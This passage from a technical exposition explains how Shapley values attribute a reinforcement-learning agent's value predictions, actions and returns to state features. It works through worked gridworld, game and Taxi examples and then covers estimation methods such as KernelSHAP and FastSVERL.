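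Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional removal for reinforcement learning, although their framework works with either rule. One reason they give is that a mixed-up state may not correspond to any state of the environment, which makes the agent's response to it hard to interpret. Another is that networks tend to use every input a little, so the benefit of giving exactly zero to unused inputs rarely arises outside contrived examples. This second reason seems weak, because an engineer with the distance critic would care that the direction's share is close to zero, even if it isn't exactly zero. Beechey and colleagues also mention Covert and colleagues, who show that conditional removal has desirable information-theoretic properties.

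Conditional removal cannot separate the two road-sign critics, which is a serious limitation for anyone who suspects that a critic has learned the wrong thing. The same problem would arise with the CoinRun critic, which responded to the place and not to the coin. If "coin in view" and "end wall in view" were two features that always occurred together, conditional removal would split the credit equally between them, whichever one the critic used. Marginal removal would give the coin almost nothing, but it would have to evaluate the critic on levels with a wall and no coin, which did not occur in its training.

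It therefore makes sense to compute both conditional and marginal shares. For the distance critic, equal conditional shares and marginal shares of 0 and −0.5 would show that the two features carry the same information but the critic uses only one of them. If the marginal shares are much larger than the difference they add up to, the next step is to check the critic's outputs on the never-visited inputs.

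### Causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues apply the *do* notation to the slots of an algorithm. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) applies it to the features themselves, so that setting one feature also changes whatever it causes. The payoff is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v^\pi(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\big]$$

and it requires a diagram of which features cause which. Both rules go by the name "interventional", which causes confusion even in recent work. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* the word refers to breaking the dependence between features, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for sampling the missing features according to the causal structure of the data.

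On the road, the junction determines both the arrow and the distance. Setting one doesn't change the other, so the causal shares equal the marginal ones. Suppose instead that an electronic sign sets its arrow according to the distance. Setting the distance to 10 miles then also makes the arrow point right, but setting the arrow doesn't change the distance. At the first junction, the direction's share becomes $(a-9)/4$ and the distance's $(7-a)/4$. For the distance critic these are 0 and −0.5, as with marginal removal. For the direction critic they are both −0.25. The distance gets a share even though this critic doesn't depend on it directly, because the distance controls the arrow.

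*Causal Shapley Values* splits such a share into a direct and an indirect effect, and here the distance's effect is entirely indirect. The paper also discusses an earlier method, asymmetric Shapley values, which uses only the orders in which causes join before their effects. With conditional payoffs and the electronic sign, this method would give the distance the whole −0.5 for both critics.

This is useful for critics only if someone can draw the causal diagram. The features of a state are often caused by earlier states and actions, and by the policy. In the key example, the agent stands at the chest with the key because its policy fetches the key first, so a different policy could need a different diagram. For some systems, engineers know more about the causes. Remman and colleagues (2022) compared causal with marginal Shapley values for a robot's policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning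 with Shapley Values* lists their study among earlier work that it describes as implicitly assuming independent features. That is unfair, because the study made the choice explicit.

### Training on partial states

One can also train a new critic for every subset of the features instead of querying the original one. If each new critic is trained on complete returns while the agent keeps acting on the full state, it learns the average return over the states it can't distinguish. Conditional removal gives the same result when applied to an accurate critic.

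Frye and colleagues checked this correspondence outside reinforcement learning. They used ten yes-or-no facts about people's use of other drugs to predict whether those people had taken LSD, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those facts. The shares of accuracy computed from these models agreed with the original model's conditional shares.

The learning algorithm can also change the explanation, even when the rewards, the route and the policy stay the same, because many critics learn from their own estimates. A critic that sees neither the arrow nor the distance can learn only one number, $V$, for both junctions. If it learns from complete returns, $V$ becomes 8.5. With temporal-difference learning, its target is $-1 + V$ at the first junction and 9 at the second, and the average of these targets equals $V$ when $V = 8$. With a baseline of 8, both features' shares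 are zero at the first junction, where the value equals the baseline, and +0.5 each at the second.

Retraining also fails to explain the original critic. If that critic wrongly valued the second junction at 20, critics trained afresh on the returns would still learn 9, and the shares would not reflect the error. Retraining can also take too much computation. The state in the small Mastermind game has 16 features, which would require 65,536 critics, one for each subset. If the agent also has to learn a new policy for every subset, as in the method of Shi and colleagues, Beechey and colleagues warn that learning may fail to converge when the agent can't see the whole state. The new policies may also differ greatly from the original, particularly if it was far from optimal.

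An alternative that takes less computation is to use a single network with a special value for "unknown". The network must be trained with this placeholder, because otherwise it won't have learned to treat it as missing information. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks this way for Connect Four, a game in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid with seven columns and try to get four in a row. They hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces but not their positions, so the agent always knew which moves were legal. Before each move they drew the hidden fraction at random, up to half of the pieces for one agent and up to all of them for another. A third agent always saw the whole board. One network produced both the move probabilities and the value estimate, so it could give either output directly for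 a partly hidden board.

Learning with hidden colours made the agents weaker. Against an opponent that simulated 1,000 games to choose its moves, the agent trained on full information won 93.6% of the time, the one trained with up to half of the colours hidden won 66%, and the one trained with up to all of them hidden won 46.9%. (All three saw every colour in these games.)

The researchers then tested the explanations on 500 boards where the agent was about to win and was at least 90% sure of its move. The correct answer was the three pieces that the move would complete into a row. Shapley values calculated without ever hiding more than half of the colours ranked at least two of those pieces in the top three on at least 75% of the boards. Allowing every colour to be hidden made the results worse, even for the agent trained that way. When more than half of the colours were hidden, that agent's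 move probabilities were essentially random on many boards, probably because so little information leaves no clearly best move to learn. Several faster methods, including DeepShap, an approximation from the SHAP package, found the winning pieces much more often than the sampled Shapley values.

Beechey and colleagues object that limiting how many features may be hidden defeats the purpose of Shapley values, since a feature's importance may appear only after enough others are hidden. This objection holds for the agent trained with at most half of the colours hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted version keeps symmetry, linearity and nullity but loses efficiency, so its shares no longer add up to the difference from a baseline. The objection doesn't apply to the agent trained on every level of hiding, whose Shapley values meet all four axioms, but that agent's payoffs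 were poor.

None of these tests used the value estimate. The researchers explained the move probabilities because the agent uses those to play, while the value estimate matters only in training. They suspect that value learning would cope better with hidden features, because a board with almost no visible colours still has a sensible value, such as an even chance of winning. That seems plausible and could be tested with the same set-up. The problem for prediction attribution would be that, during training, the agent chose its move from the same partly hidden board that it had to evaluate. The value it learned therefore reflects the effect of hidden features on both the move and the forecast, which prediction and outcome attribution are meant to separate.

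### Whose states count

Conditional and marginal removal both require a distribution over states. If the first junction made up 90% of the data instead of half, the critic's outputs would be the same, but the baseline would be 8.1. The conditional shares would shrink to −0.05 each at the first junction and grow to +0.45 each at the second.

The same effect appears in a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. When both are 2, a feature that equals 2 with probability $p$ gets a share of $1-p$, so the rarer value gets more credit. Sundararajan and Najmi regard these unequal shares as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues have good reason to disagree. If the shares explain a departure from the average, a value further from its own average should contribute more to it.

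For a critic, the natural choice is the steady-state distribution of the current policy. Beechey and colleagues suggest that in large problems one could learn it from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that many algorithms reuse for training. But a buffer can hold states that only earlier policies or random exploration reached, and those affect the shares. Suppose the vehicle sometimes tried the other route, where the sign at the next junction shows (Right, 2 miles), worth 9, and that the buffer holds the three junctions in equal numbers. A right arrow then no longer implies a long distance. At the first junction, the direction's conditional share shrinks to −0.08 and the distance's becomes −0.58. Marginal removal gives 0 and −0.67 if the critic outputs 8 for (Left, 10 miles), still an unseen combination, so the two rules nearly agree. Exploration also lets the critic learn the correct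 $a$ from data. Much of the disagreement between the rules comes from features that are correlated because of how the agent behaves.

Sampling all combinations of feature values uniformly would make the features independent and the two rules identical. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, some early work on Shapley explanations assumed this. But the baseline for the road signs would then be $(17 + a + b)/4$, so the unseen signs would affect even the baseline. For the critic with outputs of 15 and 5, it would be 9.25, higher than the value of either junction on the route.

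Continuous features cause a different problem for conditional removal. Sundararajan and Najmi note that if no other data point shares any of a point's exact feature values, then any one feature identifies the point and all features get equal shares, whatever the model does. The road signs are a small example of this, and a robot that records its joint angles to many decimal places would have the same problem in almost every state. Sundararajan and Najmi try counting values within 0.1 or 0.2 of a standard deviation as matches, but the shares change with the width of this range, and they see no clear way to choose it. For larger problems, researchers usually use a learned model of the distribution, which introduces its own errors.

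The state that most needs explaining may be one the agent has never visited, in which case the on-policy distribution contains no matching state. If a faulty sign shows (Right, 2 miles), for example, one can still use the critic's actual output when both features are known and average over matching visited states when only one is. The distance critic outputs 9, with shares of −0.25 for the direction and +0.75 for the distance. The direction critic outputs 8, with shares of −0.75 and +0.25. Conditional removal now distinguishes the two critics, but only after the vehicle has reached a sign on which their values differ.

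## Attributing the return an agent obtains to state features

Outcome attribution measures how much the features an agent sees contribute to its return. You hide some features from the policy, let the agent act and add up the rewards. This doesn't involve the critic, so two agents with the same policy get the same attribution even if one has a badly wrong critic. The method requires a rule for how the policy acts when it sees only part of a state, and a way to calculate the return from that behaviour.

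### Acting on part of a state

A trained policy gives action probabilities only for complete states. Beechey and colleagues fill the gap as they did for the critic, by averaging over the visited states that share the known features:

$$\tilde\pi_s(a \mid C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

The same thing can be done by sampling one of the matching states, in proportion to how often the agent is in it, and taking the action the policy would take there. An agent with hidden features therefore acts as if it were in the sampled state, which looks the same to it. Any probability on an action that isn't available in $s$ is set to zero, and the others are scaled up to add to 1.

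Among policies that see only the features in $C$, this policy is the closest on average to the original action probabilities, by the same squared-error argument used for the critic. It is only the best imitation of the original policy, so it may perform poorly at the task.

Behaviour attribution uses the probability of one action as the payoff. At the first road sign the vehicle turns right with probability 1. If neither feature were known, it would turn right with probability ½, because half of the junctions on its route call for a right turn. Either feature alone identifies the junction, so the direction and the distance each get +0.25 for turning right and −0.25 for turning left.

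The features contribute less equally in a small grid from the same paper, where an agent walks clockwise around four squares and sees the number and colour of its square. In square 3, which is green, it always goes north. The number alone determines this action, but the colour alone leaves both north and west possible, because the agent goes west in square 4, which is also green. For going north, the number gets +0.625 and the colour +0.125. For going west, which would be a mistake in square 3, the number gets −0.375 and the colour +0.125. The probabilities of the four directions always add to 1, so each feature's shares add to zero across them, and a feature can make one action more likely only by making others less likely.

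When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, no single action has a probability to divide among the features, so Beechey and colleagues attribute the policy's average action instead. This works for describing how a policy steers, but I would be wary of letting an agent act on the average. If a car passes an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise, then with the relevant feature hidden it would average the two and drive straight into the obstacle. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* points out that adding up discrete actions has no meaning at all, so the payoff there has to be a probability.

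Recent work uses behaviour attributions mostly as a step towards a readable copy of a policy. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, reduced Atari images to 16 numbers and computed an attribution for each. They grouped the attributions into one cluster per action, then fitted decision trees and regressions to states on the borders between clusters. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, skipped the clustering and fitted the same kinds of model to every state the agent visited, keeping the attributions only as commentary. One of their MsPacman agents took the same action throughout its recorded games, and its attributions were negligible, as they should be when observations don't affect actions. Qian and colleagues also describe the work of Beechey and colleagues as attributing the outputs of value functions, so the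 old confusion between explaining a critic and explaining an agent persists.

### From behaviour to return

The local outcome game uses the partly blind policy in the state being explained and the original policy everywhere else:

$$\tilde v^\pi_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big], \qquad \mu(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases}\tilde\pi_s(a \mid C) & \text{if } s_t = s\\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

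The payoff is the true value $v^\pi(s)$ when every feature is known. When none is known, it is the return of an agent that chooses its action in $s$ using its action probabilities averaged over states, then sees all features again afterwards. This baseline varies from state to state, whereas prediction attribution uses the same baseline for all states.

At the second road sign, turning left gives a return of 9 and turning right gives −1. A vehicle that can read neither feature turns each way half the time and gets an average return of 4.

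| State | Rule for hidden features | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Direction's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Right, 10 miles) | either rule | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (Left, 2 miles) | average over matching states | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (Left, 2 miles) | follow the arrow, otherwise guess | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The first junction shows that a feature can have different shares of behaviour, outcome and prediction. The sign determines which way the vehicle turns, so both features get positive credit for behaviour. Both routes are equally long, so neither feature gets credit for the outcome, which is the return. Each feature's share of the prediction was −0.25.

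The last row shows that the rule for hidden features matters as much here as it did for the critic. The vehicle follows the arrows, so if the arrow were covered, "2 miles" would not help it and it would have to guess. The averaging rule makes it turn left anyway, because it turns left in every visited state where the sign reads 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues work through both cases as two different agents and adopt the averaging rule for the general definition. For a policy that looks only at the arrow, marginal removal gives the last row. The 2.5 for the distance is best read as what the distance could tell someone imitating the vehicle. An engineer deciding whether to repaint the mileage on the signs would need the 0 from the last row.

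### Hiding a feature once or for the rest of the trip

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* also defines a global game, in which the features stay hidden in every state. Its payoff is the return of the partly blind policy from $s$ onwards:

$$\tilde v^{\text{global}}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid C)}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

For the vehicle at the first junction, the local game gave 0 and 0. In the global game, a vehicle that can read neither feature also has to guess at the next junction. It loses 1 point on the first move and then gets 4 on average, for a total of 3, assuming that a wrong turn on the other route also ends the trip. Knowing either feature is enough to get the full 8, so each feature gets 2.5. The local shares are 0 because the vehicle would lose nothing if this sign disappeared, while the global shares add up to the 5 points it would lose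 if it could not read any signs from here on.

These shares are still specific to a starting state, so the paper averages them over the steady-state distribution to get one number per feature. Its motivating case is a user who wants to know which parts of the road system to improve. An approaching ambulance matters a lot in a few states, whereas road markings matter a little in almost all of them. Unlike the average for predictions, this average is not zero, because the baseline isn't an average over the same states. Even the local outcome shares average 1.25 per feature over the two junctions. In the later paper, Beechey and colleagues define only the local game and say it is unclear whether averages of its shares are useful.

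In the global game, the partly blind policy can be undefined in some states. It is built from the states that the original agent visits, but an agent following it may reach a state whose known features match none of them. This problem arises less often in the local game, because the explained state is usually one that the original agent visits, and the agent observes every feature in all other states.

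### When a little knowledge hurts

Gridworld-B has five squares and a goal. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. From state 1 it must go east to state 2, and from there north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, even if the agent hits a wall and stays where it is, and reaching the goal adds 10. The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. States 1 and 2 have the same $y$, and states 2, 3 and 4 have the same $x$. The fifth square is off the optimal route, so the agent never visits it.

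Half of all episodes pass through state 1 and all of them pass through the other three, so the agent spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of the others. With nothing known, it therefore goes north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. In state 1 going north means walking into a wall. The return $v$ from there satisfies

$$v = -1 + \tfrac67\,v + \tfrac17 \cdot 7$$

where the 7 at the end is the value of state 2. The solution is $v = 0$, against 6 for an agent that sees everything. Beechey and colleagues publish the payoffs for states 1 and 2, and those for states 3 and 4 follow from the same equations.

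| State | Neither known | $x$ only | $y$ only | Both | Share of $x$ | Share of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | +4 | +2 |
| 2 | 6.83 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 7.83 | 8 | 8 | 8 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 8.83 | 9 | 9 | 9 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

In state 2, $y$ has a negative share even though the policy is optimal and $y$ is accurate. An agent that knows only that it is in the bottom row could be in state 1 or state 2. It goes east a third of the time, compared with a seventh when it knew nothing, and going east from state 2 wastes a move. If the original policy is optimal, the features' shares can't sum to a negative number, because no agent that sees only some of the features can do better, but a single feature can still mislead an agent that lacks the others.

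The prediction shares for state 1 are negative, −1.19 for $x$ and −0.52 for $y$, because a forecaster who knows the coordinates knows that the agent is on the square furthest from the goal. But in the outcome game the shares are +4 for $x$ and +2 for $y$, because knowing the coordinates keeps the agent from walking into the wall.

The 2-to-1 ratio in state 1, which the 2023 paper singles out, depends on hiding the features every time the agent is in the state, including after it bumps into the wall. If the features were hidden only for the first move, the payoffs would be 5.14 with nothing known and 5.33 with only $y$ known. The shares would fall to 0.76 for $x$ and 0.10 for $y$, so $x$ would count eight times as much as $y$. Neither convention is wrong, but they should not be mixed. The published one makes states where an agent can get stuck look much more important.

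For the global game, the 2023 paper reports contributions of 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. Recalculating them from the layout above gives 0.86 and 0.36. Giving state 1 a weight of 2/7 and state 2 a weight of 1/7 reproduces the published values exactly, so the paper probably swaps the two weights. In the recalculation, $x$ still matters more than $y$, but both contributions are smaller.

In Gridworld-C, another grid in that paper, a feature can contribute differently to behaviour and outcome, because a behaviour attribution for the best action doesn't account for how bad the alternatives are. In state 5, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, north, but the two have equal outcome shares because knowing $x$ also makes the worst action, east, more likely. In state 2, they contribute equally to the probability of going north, but $y$ has the larger outcome share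 because $x$ alone raises the chance of the worst move.

### Games in which the attributions come apart

Prediction shares and outcome shares differ most sharply in noughts and crosses against a minimax player, which chooses every move on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as possible. It never loses, so the best the agent can do is draw. The reward is −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In the position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent loses unless it takes the bottom-centre square. If the opponent's marks are hidden, the agent sometimes plays elsewhere and loses, so those two squares get the highest outcome shares. As noted earlier, every prediction share in this game is zero, so looking only at the critic would not reveal that the agent needs to see the threat.

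Predictions were flat in noughts and crosses, and in Mastermind they are misleading. The clue that one letter of AA is in the right place has a strongly negative prediction share, as described earlier, but a strongly positive outcome share. The clue leaves AB and BA as possible codes, and the agent guesses BA next. The published figure shows the shares only as colours, but you can work out how much the clue adds when it is the last feature revealed.

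Suppose the agent sees everything except the clue. After a wrong first guess, a clue of 1 is twice as likely as a clue of 0. The agent would guess BA after a 1 and BB, the only possible code, after a 0, so without the clue it guesses BA two thirds of the time and BB one third. In the actual state, BA is right half of the time, and otherwise the agent loses 1 point before it gets the code, for an average return of −0.5. BB is certainly wrong and leaves the agent to choose between AB and BA with one guess left, for an average return of −1.5. The weighted average over both guesses is −0.83, so seeing the clue adds 0.33 to the return.

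Without the clue, the forecaster estimates −0.33, a weighted average of −0.5, the value of the actual state, and 0, the value of the state in which the code must be BB. The clue lowers the estimate to −0.5.

At the start of the same game, the empty board has large behaviour shares because it makes the agent guess AA. Its prediction shares are large and negative because the agent has the most points still to lose at that stage. Its outcome shares are zero because all four first guesses are equally good. In the final state, when the clues leave only AB, the previous guess and its clues get high behaviour, outcome and prediction shares.

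Minesweeper is the largest of these problems, with one feature for each of the 16 squares. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and the researchers estimated the outcome payoffs by playing the game out many times. In both of the successive states they explained, square (4, 2) has by far the largest outcome share. Several opened squares reveal the position of the first mine, so hiding any one of them reduces the agent's return only slightly, but only the number on (4, 2) shows where the second mine is. I find this the most convincing of the published results, because few people would have picked out that square by looking at the board, yet anyone can check the reason once it is pointed out.

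In the second state of the same example, the two unopened squares that hide mines have negative outcome shares. The 2023 paper suggests that this is because seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. Behaviour attributions support this, since unopened squares contribute positively to the probability of being opened. In the first state, the square hiding the first mine, (3, 2), also contributes positively to its own probability of being opened, but its outcome share is not negative. There, seeing that (3, 2) is unopened raises the probability of opening (4, 2), the best move, much more than the probability of opening (3, 2) itself. Outcome shares measure how much a feature is worth to the agent, but finding out why requires the behaviour shares and usually some further work.

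In the Taxi environment, the agent sees the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. It loses 1 point per step, gains 20 for a delivery, and loses another 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. In the first state examined, the taxi is driving south towards a passenger at location B who wants to go to G. The passenger's location makes the largest contribution to the agent's behaviour, as expected, while the destination makes a small negative one. This is probably because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location may drive to the destination first. The 2023 paper reports that seeing the destination also lowers the return.

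That paper also reported that $y$ mattered more than $x$, but the two coordinates had accidentally been swapped. It explained the ranking by saying that an agent that knows its column but not its row might be on the passenger's square, so it sometimes tries a pick-up in the wrong place and incurs the penalty. In the corrected figures of 2025, both coordinates have positive outcome shares and $x$ has the larger one, while their behaviour shares are similar. Beechey and colleagues say that the original discussion was not entirely incorrect but looked at only some of the combinations of known features, whereas a Shapley value averages over all of them. The episode is still worrying, because the people who invented the method gave a plausible explanation for the wrong ranking in a problem with four features, and nothing in the explanation revealed the mistake.

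In the second Taxi state, the passenger is on board and the destination is B. The passenger's location and the destination now have similar, large behaviour shares, and the outcome shares follow the same pattern. Having the passenger on board also raises the predicted value, whereas the passenger's location lowered it in the first state.

Most of these examples are small and chosen to make a point. To check that outcome and prediction attributions also differ elsewhere, the 2023 paper compared them in every state of a randomly built 10×10 grid with 80 open squares, and found persistent differences. None of the experiments uses a neural-network policy, and *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of testing among the method's limits.

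### Features that matter without informing a choice

Rachum and colleagues also point out that outcome attribution measures how useful a feature is for making decisions. A feature can be deeply involved in how the environment works and still receive an attribution of zero if knowing it wouldn't change what the agent ought to do.

For example, suppose it rains on half of the vehicle's trips, each move in the rain loses 2 points instead of 1, and the sensor reading "rain" is a third state feature. The vehicle drives the same way in any weather. Rain then lowers the return from the first junction by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The reading's outcome share is zero at both junctions, because hiding it doesn't change any turn. But a critic that has learned the correct values uses the reading. On a wet trip, its prediction share at the first junction is −0.92, the largest of the three features.

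Giving rain an attribution of zero is probably consistent with the method's purpose. Its stated aim in 2023 was to find what the features contribute to the agent's performance by asking what happens when the agent can't see them, and the 2025 paper explicitly describes the method as explaining the indirect effect of information on the return through behaviour. This suits a user who wants to know which parts of the road system need better signs. Rain should get zero in that case, because a better rain sensor wouldn't increase the vehicle's return. But the zero would be badly misleading to a user deciding whether to resurface the road so that rain no longer slowed the traffic.

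I think the objection is right about the vocabulary. Beechey and colleagues introduce the outcome game by asking how an agent's $x$-coordinate influences its expected return at a given location. Most readers would take that influence to include the fact that some locations are further from the goal than others, but the outcome game excludes it. In Gridworld-A, the row determines whether the return is 8 or 9, but its outcome share is zero because the agent goes north whatever it sees. "Outcome attribution" is short for "the part of the outcome that depends on the agent being able to see this feature", and a report on an agent should say so at least once if it uses the short name.

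Rachum and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley calculation but replacing the return with a behaviour measure, which is any function that turns a policy into one number, larger when the policy shows some pattern more strongly. For tailgating, the measure could be the average probability of not slowing down across a fixed set of situations in which another car is close ahead. The Shapley values would then show how much each feature contributes to the tailgating. They analyse the idea but don't implement it.

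If the measure is simply an average of action probabilities, the result would not be new, because by linearity each feature's share is the average of its ordinary behaviour attributions over the chosen situations. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour attributions, like prediction attributions, average to zero over the steady-state distribution, so a measure that covered everything the agent normally encounters would give every feature a share of zero. Restricting the measure to moments with a car close ahead avoids this, and the shares would then explain why the agent slows down less, or more, in those moments than it does on average.

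## Estimating the attributions when states and features are many

The earlier examples needed only a handful of payoffs each. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, so each extra feature doubles the number of payoffs, and under conditional removal each payoff is also an average over the matching states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) say that the computation needed to explain one state is on the order of $2^n$ times the number of states. They describe a version of Mastermind with 15 features and just over 100,000 states as the practical limit for exact behaviour and prediction attributions. By their formula, explaining one state of that game takes up to 3.3 billion terms.

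Outcome attributions take far more computation. Each payoff is the expected return of a separate policy that hides a particular set of features in a particular state, rather than an average of numbers that the critic or policy already gives. In that Mastermind game, there are returns to estimate for more than 3 billion such policies. Even a version with 8 features and 53 states has 13,568.

### Sampling orders and fitting a regression

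The Shapley value is an average over the orders in which players can join, so the simplest shortcut is to sample orders at random. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes a procedure that draws a random order, adds the players one at a time to an empty set, and records how much the payoff changes at each step. After many orders, it averages each player's changes. Each order of $n$ features needs about $n$ payoffs, rather than one for each of the $2^n$ subsets.

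At the first road sign, the direction's contribution is −0.5 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so its true share is −0.25. The average over $m$ random orders has a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{m}$. With 100 orders the error is 0.025, a tenth of the size of the true share, and halving it requires 400 orders. The changes within each order add up to the full difference from the baseline, so efficiency holds exactly in any sample.

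The payoffs can be sampled too. Shares are weighted sums of payoffs, so replacing each conditional average with the critic's output for one randomly drawn matching state adds noise but no bias. If the payoffs are biased, sampling more orders won't remove that bias. *MeClear* (2026), which divides credit among the stored memories of a language-model agent, analyses the error from sampling orders while holding the estimated payoffs fixed, but in reinforcement learning the error in the payoffs is often the larger concern.

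KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator of the SHAP family, uses regression instead. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as fitting a linear model to sampled subsets of features, with weights derived from Shapley's formula. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values solve a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{C\sim p}\Big[\big(w(C)-w(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\big)^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=w(N)-w(\emptyset)$$

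$$p(C)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)},\qquad 0<|C|<n$$

The shares are the numbers that best predict every subset's payoff when added together, provided they predict the full payoff exactly. State 1 of Gridworld-B is an example. In its outcome game, $x$ alone raises the return from 0 to 6, $y$ alone raises it to 4, and both together raise it to 6. The separate gains add up to 10, which is 4 more than the joint gain. Subtracting 2 from each gives the smallest squared error and yields 4 and 2, the shares found earlier. The distribution $p$ gives the highest probability to very small and very large subsets. With 16 features, any given single feature is 3,432 times as likely to be drawn as any given set of eight.

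General-purpose estimators are still improving. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only the odd component of the game, the part that changes sign when you swap a subset for its complement. The rest of the game has the same payoff for a subset and its complement, so it doesn't affect the Shapley values: the changes a player makes to it in any order and in the reverse order cancel. *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses Gaussian processes with the same symmetry. These methods need fewer payoffs, but each payoff takes as much computation as before.

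Another option is to use fewer players. Qian and colleagues, for example, reduce an Atari agent's 28,224 pixel values to 16 learned features. However, a learned feature has no predefined meaning, unlike a feature such as "has key".

Beechey and Şimşek reject sampling for a different reason. An estimate for one state cannot be reused for another, and it goes out of date when the policy changes. Their method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate the payoffs and the shares for any state.

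### A network for the payoffs

To explain predictions, the first network receives a state with some features hidden and tries to output the critic's estimate for the complete state. A marker value that no real feature takes stands in for each hidden one. For a state $s$ drawn from the agent's experience and a random subset $C$, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{C}\,\big|\hat v^\pi(s)-\hat v(s\mid C;\beta)\big|^2$$

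where $\beta$ stands for the network's weights. This loss can't reach zero, because states with different estimates can look the same once features are hidden. For the road signs, the best guess with both features hidden still leaves the squared error of 0.25 worked out earlier. The error can be zero for the other three subsets, so if training draws all four equally often, the loss can't fall below 0.0625.

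The network's squared error is lowest when it outputs the average over the matching states, which is the payoff in the prediction game. Beechey and Şimşek prove this with much the same squared-error argument as before, assuming that the network is flexible enough and that training finds the best weights. The result holds only for states that the agent visits and subsets that are drawn in training. In theory, any marker outside the features' range would work, but large ones made training unstable, so Beechey and Şimşek chose values close to the real range.

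FastSVERL only imitates the trained agent's critic, including the critic's errors, and does not change the agent. The Connect Four agents, by contrast, had to choose their moves from masked inputs.

### A network for the shares

The second network takes a complete state and outputs all $n$ shares at once. Its loss is the least-squares objective above, averaged over visited states, with the first network supplying the payoffs. Nothing forces its outputs to add up correctly, so a final step spreads the shortfall equally:

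$$\phi_i=\hat\phi_i(s)+\frac1n\Big(\hat v^\pi(s)-\hat v^\pi_s(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j(s)\Big)$$

This step recovers the Shapley values from the outputs that minimize the loss without the constraint. In the three-party parliament, where one party alone gets 0 and any two get 1, those outputs are 0.4 for each party, which add up to 1.2. The correction subtracts a third of the excess 0.2 from each, which gives the Shapley value of ⅓. It works for every game because $p$ is symmetric in the features, so imposing the constraint shifts every share by the same amount.

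Even at that optimum, the loss in the parliament example is 0.1, because no set of shares adds up to the right payoff for every coalition. Beechey and Şimşek correctly say that a loss of zero would mean the second network had learned to explain the first one's approximations, but when three or more features interact, even a perfectly trained network will usually have a loss well above zero. The training loss of either network is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

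### Why outcomes are the harder case

To explain outcomes, a single value function, $V(s\mid s_e,C)$, replaces the billions of separate problems. It takes the state being explained, $s_e$, and the known features, $C$, as extra inputs, and estimates the returns of the local outcome game for every pair of $s_e$ and $C$. Another masked network, trained on the policy's outputs, provides the averaged action probabilities that the game uses in $s_e$.

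Beechey and Şimşek train the value function in two ways. The on-policy version collects new experience, drawing a state to explain and a subset of features at every step. The agent acts on partial information only if it is in the drawn state. In a game with millions of states this will rarely happen, so almost all of the new steps would come from the original policy.

The off-policy version learns action values $Q(s,a\mid s_e,C)$ from the agent's training experience, then averages them, weighted by the partly blind action probabilities. This needs no new interaction, but the old data must contain the mistakes that a partly blind agent would make. At the second road sign, for example, the payoff with nothing known depends on what happens after a right turn, and a vehicle that has always turned left has no record of that. Experience from early in training, when the agent was still exploring,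 may include it.

If a simulator is available, one can run each case directly. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) does this for a different question, where the players are the actions of one episode instead of state features. It samples subsets of the actions and simulates an alternative episode for each.

Outcome attributions thus depend on three learned parts, the action probabilities, the returns and the shares, each of which relies on the one before. An error in the action probabilities makes the agent take the wrong actions in $s_e$, which distorts the returns and then the shares. The final correction doesn't repair this, because it only makes the shares add up to the estimated difference from the baseline. If the estimated baseline is 1 too low, the sum of the shares will be 1 too high. There is also no proof that the return estimates converge, because a neural network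 learns them partly from its own estimates, and this kind of learning has no general convergence guarantee.

### How accurate the networks were

Beechey and Şimşek tested their estimates on a version of Mastermind with two guesses at a two-letter code, which has 8 features and 53 states. The agent was a deep Q-network, and they repeated each experiment 20 times. They compared the estimates for all three parts of the outcome explanation with exact values. Every mean squared error, averaged over states and features, was below 0.01. This means the root-mean-square error was below 0.1, in a game where returns range from −2 to 1.

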